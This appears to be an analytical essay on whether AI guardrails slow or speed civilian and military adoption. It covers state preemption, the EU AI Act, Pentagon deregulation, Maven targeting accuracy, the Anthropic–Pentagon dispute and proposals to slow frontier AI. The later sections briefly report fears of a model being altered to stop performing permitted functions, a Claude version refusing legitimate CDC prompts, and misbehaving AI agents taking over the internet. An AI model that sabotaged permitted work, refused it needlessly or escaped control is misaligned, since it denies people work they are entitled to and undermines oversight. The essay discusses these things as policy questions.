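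In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senators have been negotiating a bill that would override state laws too, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But the House draft covers state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it might do little for the retailer, whose trouble is with laws on AI use.

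Castro's most original point is that professional licensing boards can keep AI out of their fields. A health board made up mostly of physicians has little reason to approve an AI service that would compete with them. Boards of accountants, lawyers and counsellors could have the same conflict of interest. Their power comes from licensing laws much older than AI, so repealing AI laws would not solve the problem.

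The strongest argument for fewer rules is that people can see the harm a rule prevents more easily than the harm it causes. When an AI tool misreads a scan, the patient can be identified, and a lawsuit or news coverage may follow. But if a two-year approval process keeps a good tool out of a hospital, nobody can name the patients whose tumours it would have caught. People would also have some protection without special AI laws. Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, point out that American negligence, employment and civil rights law already applies to companies that use AI.

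Castro wants the government to promote AI as well as regulate it less. He proposes a national strategy that picks ten sectors, sets adoption targets for them and makes agencies explain any shortfall to Congress. His model is the National Broadband Plan of 2010, which set out how to deploy broadband and how to use it in fields such as health care and education. He also wants the government to help build a market for AI, citing electronic health records, which American doctors took up after the government spent roughly $40 billion. This example supports his case less than he suggests, because the 2009 law behind most of the spending paid only doctors and hospitals that used federally certified record systems.

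### The case for rules

Rules can speed adoption when buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. A small hospital cannot easily tell whether a tool reads scans correctly, because it would need a large set of scans with known diagnoses, whereas a programmer can judge a coding assistant in an afternoon.

Suppose a good tool would gain the hospital $100,000 a year and a bad one would cost it $80,000 in errors and wasted time. If half the tools on the market are good, a tool chosen blindly is worth $10,000 on average, so the hospital will not pay $30,000 for one. If a compulsory test removed enough bad tools that nine in ten were good, the average would rise to $82,000 and the hospital would buy. But if bad tools passed the test as often as good ones, the average would stay at $10,000 and the test would only add a fee.

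Buyers also want to know who pays if something goes wrong. Camille Stewart Gloster, a White House cyber official under Biden, expects lawsuits to settle this in the United States. In CyberScoop's *Critics warn America's 'move fast' AI strategy* she warned that "bad facts make bad law", meaning that a ruling on an extreme case may set a precedent that works badly for ordinary ones. A cautious firm might wait years for enough rulings to know what it could be liable for.

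Shared standards save companies from repeating the same work. Abiri reports that IBM cut the time it needs to clear outside data for use by 58% after it adopted common standards for recording where data comes from. But the figure is IBM's own, and companies can agree on such standards without a law. Abiri's evidence from China is better. Baidu waited six months to pass review, but most leading Chinese models after it passed within weeks, once the paperwork followed a standard form.

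Rules can even help employees who want to use AI carefully. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, describes staff who cite legal risk to get funding for testing and oversight that managers would otherwise treat as optional.

One bad accident could hurt careful users of AI along with careless ones. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers call effective risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They fear a disaster that turns the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. But American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors were becoming more expensive.

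Egan and her co-authors mostly want the government to prepare for threats to national security. They propose more money for its AI testing centre, protection for whistleblowers and emergency drills. These measures might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not help a hospital choose a tool for reading scans. The three also oppose "onerous regulations", so their position is closer to the White House's than their emphasis on risk suggests.

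Smaller scandals can also lose a company customers. Several countries threatened to ban or restrict Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it generated millions of fake nude and sexualised images of real people. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that American rules are too weak for American AI to win wide adoption in places like Europe, where standards are often higher. But Chinese open models have spread among foreign developers largely because they are cheap, so a country evidently doesn't need strong rules at home to win customers abroad.

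Abiri goes further than the others and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. One of his main examples is the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, where firms test new products under supervision. The regulator authorised firms in the sandbox in 40% less time than usual, and firms that finished testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

The 40% figure compares the sandbox with the regulator's ordinary process, so it shows that a quick review is better than a slow one, but not that a review is better than none. The firms that attracted 6.6 times as much investment were probably better to begin with, since the regulator had accepted them and they had completed the tests. Abiri also cites an academic study of the same sandbox that found a 15% increase in funding, which is probably closer to the true effect.

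He also cites California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, which helped Tesla grow. But that mandate required carmakers to sell the new technology. The equivalent for AI would be an order to use AI, not a safety test.

### How long a delay is worth it?

A rule can both delay adoption and win over doubtful buyers, so its net effect depends on the size of each. Suppose that without a rule, 40% of firms adopt an AI tool immediately. With the rule, all firms wait six months for test results, and then 60% adopt because they trust the tool. From month 6 on, more firms use the tool with the rule than without it, but without the rule, 40% of firms have already used it for six months. The table shows total use per 100 firms in firm-months, where one firm-month is one firm using the tool for one month.

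| By the end of month | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 0 |
| 12 | 480 | 360 |
| 18 | 720 | 720 |
| 24 | 960 | 1,080 |
| 36 | 1,440 | 1,800 |

Total use with the rule equals total use without it at month 18 and is higher afterwards. That month is the delay times the uptake with the rule, divided by the gain in uptake (6 × 60 ÷ 20 = 18).

The result is very sensitive to both numbers. If the delay is a year instead of six months, the rule catches up only at month 36. If the delay is six months but only 50% of firms adopt, it catches up at month 30, and if only 45% adopt, at month 54, when the tool would probably be long out of date. If the rule does not raise uptake, it never catches up.

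Adoption without the rule would probably not stay at 40% either. Suppose it rose by one percentage point a month until it also reached 60%, at month 20. Total use by then would be 1,000 firm-months without the rule and 840 with it. Adoption would be equal from then on, so total use with the rule would never catch up. But an accident could lower adoption without the rule. If a scandal cut it from 40% to 20% at month 12, total use with the rule would catch up at month 15.

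How much a rule can raise adoption probably depends on the kind of work. Programmers adopted AI quickly without any certificate because they can run the code and see whether it works. A trusted test can help more in jobs where errors are serious or data is private. Medical secretaries, for example, use AI far less than their tasks would allow.

### What experiments have found

The best experimental evidence supports the deregulators' claim that guardrails slow adoption. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand American managers about their plans for AI, after randomly choosing what each one read about regulation. Some read about a proposed law that would cover AI in every industry. Others read about their own industry's regulator, about existing negligence, employment and civil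 rights law, or about California's privacy law.

Larsen and Lee found that managers who read about a general AI law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. These managers also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI software. Industry-specific rules had a smaller effect on adoption, according to the working-paper version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*. Regulation had no clear effect in the car industry, which Larsen and Lee attribute to the road safety regulator's encouraging attitude to self-driving cars. On this evidence, a general law deters firms more than an industry-specific one from a regulator they know.

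If a real rule reduced uptake by 16%, adoption in the example would fall from 40% of firms to about 34% instead of rising to 60%, and the rule would never lead to more use of AI. But the managers read only about rules that might apply to them, not that the products on offer had passed a test or that their customers would be more willing to accept AI. The experiment could therefore detect how a rule discourages adoption but hardly any of the ways it might encourage it. It also measured intentions, and the researchers ran it before ChatGPT existed.

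Reading about existing law also made managers more reluctant to adopt AI, and this effect was among the strongest. Scrapping AI laws would therefore leave much of their caution in place. Managers who read about regulation also gave more weight to safety, so they may have been right to drop some uses of AI.

Experiments on reassuring the public have found less. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) analysed 478 responses from people who read about AI in cars described with one of those two words. The two groups did not clearly differ in their intention to use it. The study compared two flattering words with no test behind either, so its result is better evidence about advertising than about certification. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of this.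 An experiment using a real certificate that some products had failed to get would be much more informative.

### What firms say holds them back

Few firms seem to be waiting for a change in the law. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked American firms that did not plan to use AI why they did not, and the most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business. Neither a new safety standard nor the repeal of an old rule would do much to persuade those firms to adopt AI, though better products might.

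Other firms may lack what they need to use AI well. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that bought ChatGPT's business version, found that public companies were more likely to adopt it if they had already spent more per employee on overheads, research and software. The link with overheads was half as strong and no longer statistically clear when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy firms. This is a correlation too, and richer firms may buy more of everything. Still, the finding fits the J-curve argument that firms need years of other investment before they benefit from AI.

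### People use AI that they don't trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on trust in AI, seems at first to support the case for rules. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and was carried out for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
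| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |

People in emerging economies trust AI more and use it more. Trust may not be the cause of the higher use, because these people have also had more training, and using a tool often may lead people to trust it. The survey also found more trust and more use among people who are younger, richer or better educated, and any of these differences could raise both.

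In the same survey, 58% of people in advanced economies use AI regularly and only 39% trust it, so at least 19 in every 100 use it without trusting it. Trust has also fallen while use has risen. In the 17 countries where the team ran a similar survey in late 2022, just before ChatGPT, people were less trusting of AI and more worried about it two years later.

The survey questions are part of the explanation. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. A person can use a chatbot to write letters every day and still object to an algorithm that decides who gets a job. When people choose AI for themselves, its usefulness seems to matter more than trust. Trust probably matters more when a hospital or an employer uses AI on other people, who may complain, sue or go elsewhere.

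People want rules for AI. In the Melbourne survey, 70% said AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought current laws were adequate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in AI in public administration. But neither result shows that people would use AI more if they got the rules they want.

Enthusiasm for AI is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Castro cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 84% of Chinese people but only 38% of Americans were excited about AI, and he worries that gloomy politicians discourage adoption. But by late 2025, working-age people in the two countries were using generative AI at roughly similar rates. Use has grown much faster in China, so enthusiasm may still affect how quickly people adopt it. Younger Americans generally use AI more than older ones, yet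 in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 26% of adults under 30 said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

More AI use is not always better. Two thirds of the employees in the Melbourne survey had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. A country gains most from warranted trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. A good test could raise use of the tools that pass it and lower use of the rest, but the lower use would count as a loss when adoption is measured in firm-months.

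### What Europe's laws have done so far

The deregulators' best evidence from real laws is the research on privacy. Larsen and Lee conclude that most government privacy mandates have slowed technology adoption and reduced innovation, although too little protection can also deter customers. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store then disappeared and launches of new apps fell by half. They counted apps rather than users, so the effect on use may have been smaller.

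Supporters of privacy law offer less evidence. In Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025), Ron De Jesus, an executive at a company that sells privacy software, claimed without giving figures that such laws reassured the public and so led more people to use health wearables and smart home assistants.

The GDPR probably does not explain much of the gap between Europe and America. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that privacy rules burden small firms but puts much more blame on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Data on AI use fits her view, since Bick and colleagues traced nearly all of the transatlantic gap in adoption to differences in workforces, firms and employers' encouragement. The law can therefore explain little of that gap, unless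 legal worries make European employers less encouraging.

Australia is a useful comparison because it had no general AI law at the time of the four-country survey of executives. Only 59% of its firms used AI, compared with 78% of American firms, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

The AI Act cannot yet show whether guardrails slow or speed adoption, because its most demanding duties have not started. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It also simplified obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Banks welcomed the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers when a chatbot was being used, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes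 "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time.

The delay may itself discourage adoption. Until December 2027, a company choosing a hiring system will know that new duties are coming but not how regulators will apply them. It will also have no certificate of quality, which could help it choose and might make up for that uncertainty.

### Two rules from aviation

In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The aviation industry had asked for this because it believed flying could not reach its commercial potential until the government made it safer. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than 170,000 in 1929. Certification did not prevent this growth, though other changes also contributed to it. The government built lit airways and paid airlines to carry mail, aircraft became larger, and Charles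 Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made aviation hugely popular.

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because of the noise of sonic booms. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it also covered any future aircraft quiet enough to disturb nobody, which removed much of the reason to develop one. Supersonic travel faced other obstacles too. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde, which was extremely expensive to run, a few months before the ban took effect. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it and write a noise standard instead.

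Regulators could make the same mistake with AI. A law that requires a doctor to read every scan makes sense while AI tools make more errors than doctors, but it would still apply after the tools became better. A limit on the error rate would protect patients just as well and would allow better tools.

### How to measure the effect

Researchers could measure both numbers in the example when the AI Act's high-risk duties start. From December 2027 the duties will cover AI that screens job applicants but not AI that drafts advertisements. Researchers could record how many firms in Europe and the United States use each kind of tool before and after that date. If European firms fell behind American ones in using hiring tools but not advertising tools, the law would be the likely reason.

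Researchers would need to track how long firms take to start using a tool after deciding to buy it, and what share are using it two or three years later. They would also need to start soon, because some firms will probably change their plans before the duties begin, as the managers in the experiment did after reading about a proposed law. American states whose laws differ from their neighbours' allow a similar comparison, at least until Congress overrides them.

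## Do guardrails slow or speed military adoption?

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has been removing its own rules so that it can use AI sooner. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether guardrails slow military adoption, but in the same months the Pentagon also changed AI suppliers and fought a war with Iran, so no single change explains the results.

### Orders to move faster

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (it now calls itself the Department of War), sent its leaders a six-page strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. The strategy rests on the judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. An imperfectly aligned model might ignore an instruction or pursue a goal in a way nobody intended.

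He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying AI. Seven "pace-setting projects", from new combat tactics to AI agents for office work, had to hold first demonstrations within six months. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not add their own limits.

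In June Trump gave all the national security agencies similar orders in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told them to make the best models widely available "without delay" and revoked Biden's October 2024 memorandum, including its ban on leaving nuclear launches to algorithms. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first.

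Trump did keep some guardrails. One of his four "pillars" is assurance, which means testing and documentation that show a system does what its maker claims, within known limits. He gave officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods and Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that he pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

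The fullest criticism comes from Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Jordan Kane has advised Congress and the Pentagon, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They welcome much of the deregulation, but point out that Trump named no office to carry out assurance and gave it no money. (They also attribute the 30-day target to Trump's memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's strategy.)

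### Why approval is so slow

Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is secure enough. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single approval can take 12 to 18 months. That was tolerable when software changed rarely, but AI companies now release new models every few months.

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months and approval takes 16 months. By the time soldiers are allowed to use a model, four newer ones are out. In METR's tests, the length of software tasks models can handle has been doubling roughly every four months, so by that measure the soldiers' model could handle tasks only about a sixteenth as long as the newest model could. An opponent that approved models in four months would have one that could handle tasks about eight times as long as the soldiers' model could.

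That is a strong argument for haste, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has made a similar one. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), he says the department has long used too little AI.

But a security approval shows only whether software would put the network at risk, not whether it does its job well. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to speed up these approvals by granting provisional ones and then monitoring the software continuously. They want it to keep a separate test of whether a model does what its supplier claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. So Hegseth's critics would also loosen the security approval rule, which is the one he has the best reason to attack.

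### What happened to the testers

American law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that these tests account for 21% of the cost of developing a fixed-wing aircraft and 15% of the cost of developing a guided weapon. They can also take so long that the product loses its value. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, a year after the contract. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to get rid of it in 2024.

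Rushed weapons programmes have also gone badly. The maker of THAAD, a missile defence system, blamed years of failed tests on rushed development, and the US Army received its first system 16 years after the contract. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing the aircraft, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy.

Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks. Steckler thinks fast approval works for cheap drones because units can throw away the bad ones. He wants more scrutiny of systems that do complex jobs, and he wants the Pentagon to expand its testing staff.

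In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing. Kane and Chaudhry put the cut at roughly half, while Steckler puts it at nearly 74% of the office's staff and 80% of its budget. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A smaller unit, the Responsible AI Office, began to write clearer testing procedures this spring and then lost staff as well. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them.

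Cutting testers does not reduce the number of weapons that legally require a test, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. With fewer testers, either the queue gets longer or the office reviews fewer systems, and the 100 dropped programmes suggest that it chose to review fewer. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon meanwhile relies on suppliers' own measurements of their products.

### The missed deadline

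The first demonstrations were due by 9 July. On 18 August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the date and had not commented on the projects' progress. They think the Pentagon removed barriers without building the capacity to use AI widely. Besides the slow approvals, they list shortages of skilled staff, computing power, usable data and independent evaluation.

The missed deadline could mean that removing rules doesn't work, or only that other obstacles were bigger. Suppose a secret AI system needs a security approval that takes 15 months, an engineer whose clearance takes 10 months and a computing site whose accreditation takes 24. If all three run at the same time, the system is ready after 24 months, and cutting the approval to one month would save no time unless the accreditation also got faster. If they run one after another, the same cut would reduce the total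 from 49 months to 35.

The slowest rule also probably still applied in practice. A mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers found none whose approvals took less than six months. Congress has told the armed services to accept one another's approvals, but they often repeat the whole review. If approvals had hardly sped up by July, the missed deadline is weak evidence about the effect of faster approvals.

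The Replicator drone programme, which worked under the old rules, also missed its deadline. But when permission was the main obstacle, the Pentagon moved quickly. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI suppliers allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. The most likely explanation for July is that the rules were one obstacle among several, and that the board had no power over the shortages of people and machines. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing which step delayed each project.

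### Too little trust and too much

Kane and Chaudhry argue that a 30-day deadline defeats its own purpose because if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. One warship captain, for example, put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis because he had no doctrine or training to settle his doubts.

That captain may not be typical. Use of generative AI in Maven rose greatly during the war with Iran, although the Pentagon had published no recent figures on its accuracy. Many soldiers will use a tool that nobody has independently tested, particularly if it saves them hours of work. Untested AI may therefore do more harm because soldiers trust it too much than because they trust it too little.

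The Patriot air defence system is the best-known military example. In 2003 Patriot batteries over Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely in automatic mode, and the crews had learned to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that when the system's assumptions no longer held, the crews had no way to question its sensor data. Kane and Chaudhry use the case as a warning about language models, which are newer and less predictable, but they also note that the Patriot had been tested for decades. Testing the machine was evidently not enough, because the failure lay in how the machine and its crew worked together.

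Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They did worse at monitoring than the volunteers without it. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

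In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify objects with help from an AI or a human adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers might behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a short introductory course could lead soldiers who distrust AI to rely on it too much. Hegseth's strategy gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

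The most important military figures come from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the Maven software. It identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme can say whether the software has caught up since. It has probably improved, given how fast AI has advanced, but the Pentagon has no independent way to measure this.

Officers review what the software finds, so they can catch a wrong identification before it leads to a strike. How many they catch depends on how carefully they look. Suppose the software marks 1,000 objects and gets 600 right. If officers catch nine in ten of the 400 mistakes, 640 identifications remain, of which 40, or about 6%, are wrong. If they are in a hurry and catch only half, 800 remain, of which 200, or 25%, are wrong.

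Military plans for AI leave little time to check each target. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If a cell of about 20 people made them, as in the Army's exercises, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, a system called Lavender marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would be about 3,700 people. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than a particular AI error, in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran.

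Relying on software only where it is reliable works better than always following it or always ignoring it. Suppose an analyst identifies 84% of objects correctly whether or not an image is clear, while the software gets 95% right in clear images and 50% in blurred ones, and half the images are blurred. An analyst who always follows the software is right 72.5% of the time. One who ignores it is right 84% of the time. One who follows it only on clear images is right 89.5% of the time. The analyst can do this only if somebody has tested the software on both kinds of image and passed on the results. In this example, that guardrail increases use of the software where it works and reduces it where it doesn't.

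### Should soldiers decide what to trust?

Another answer is to leave the judgement to the people who use AI in the field, rather than to engineers or lawyers. Hegseth's strategy leans this way. He wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their reactions "within days not years", and decide future funding mainly by how much people use each system and how it affects missions. A Ukrainian soldier put it more bluntly, telling Steckler "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it" when asked about the risk that new technology would fail at the front.

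Soldiers often recognize equipment problems before officials do. American testing did not prepare the Switchblade drone for Russian jamming, and units in Ukraine discovered the problem. Apache units left their Shadow drones at home years before the Army admitted that pairing the two had failed. Steckler wants soldiers to be able to report bad equipment anonymously, and he thinks field testing by users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow jobs.

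The approach fails when users can't see the mistakes. A drone pilot knows within seconds whether the drone reached its target, but an officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside, so experience won't correct misplaced trust. The Patriot crews also used their system in the field, and they had learned from experience to trust it. Hegseth's funding rule could make this worse, since a system that people trust too much will score very well on usage.

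Some errors also harm civilians, who have no say in whether the military keeps using the product. This is why American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Soldiers shouldn't decide alone whether a target is lawful, even though lawyers are poor judges of whether a drone can survive jamming.

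### Anthropic's two limits

The fiercest dispute has been over whether a supplier may set limits. Both sides accept most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for them, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract enforced these limits, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

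The two limits did not prevent adoption. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. One guardrail did hinder use at the Centers for Disease Control, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

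Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which lets the government shut out companies that might spy or commit sabotage. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and American commanders used Claude, through Maven, to help choose targets.

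Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but that the appeals court in Washington, D.C. then refused to suspend the designation while it considered the other case. The appeals judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

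The government argues that people who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But it says a company whose technology is inside military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". There was also a worry about sabotage, because if nobody can inspect a model, the Pentagon has to trust whoever makes it. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

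Anthropic's first argument is that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei said he based the limits on the model's behavior, not on a wish to second-guess military operations. Anthropic has tested the model more than anyone, so this argument deserves weight, but it would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. The second argument is that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That may well be true, but it is a reason for Congress to change the law, and a company has no special authority to fill the gap. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier.

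On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, violating the First Amendment, and that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government hadn't acted as if it really feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

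On 25 September, the appeals court ruled two to one for the opposite result under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security functions that the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work.

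On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

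The dispute has had mixed effects on adoption. The Pentagon lost a model that its staff already used, but it now depends less on one company, which was a reasonable aim in wartime. The dispute did not drive other suppliers away, as eight were willing to join the Pentagon's secret networks. But removing limits also has drawbacks. Steckler reports criticism and resignations at OpenAI and Google DeepMind after they signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic wanted. The law firm Holland & Knight expects that some companies may need separate military and commercial products (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*). Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

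Neither the companies nor the Pentagon is ideal for setting the limits. Kane and Chaudhry see problems with leaving such decisions to companies, but think the Pentagon can hardly claim to be the sole judge of proper use when it can't independently test what it buys. "Any lawful use" also leaves the Pentagon a lot of room on autonomous weapons, because one of the main rules is its own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls that wording loose by design, and Trump told Hegseth to update the directive. Congress could write a firmer limit into law that would bind every supplier equally and that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive.

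## If adoption matters most, can a country slow the frontier without losing?

Rules on how soldiers or hospitals use AI apply to models that already exist. During 2026, a growning number of people in the industry also called for limits on building the next ones. Someone who puts adoption first has reason to agree, because if a country gains most from using existing AI widely, it should lose little when its laboratories take longer to build new models.

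That inference needs four premises:

1. Wide use matters more to a country's wealth and power than having the best model.
2. A limit at the frontier leaves adopters free to use the tools they want.
3. Existing models give adopters enough to do while they wait for better ones.
4. Rivals do not use the delay to overtake.

History gives some support to the claim that wide use of a technology matters more than leading at its frontier, although the claim would fail if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a country can slow the frontier without losing also depends on which limit it chooses and how long the limit lasts.

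### Proposals and delays in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown itself, because each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

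The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a more ambitious plan the same month. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means as slower research, more transparency from the laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, so the group expects people to adopt AI on a huge scale long before superintelligence. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor.

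Amodei proposed a milder slowdown in his September essay. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He proposed this partly because he feared that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow.

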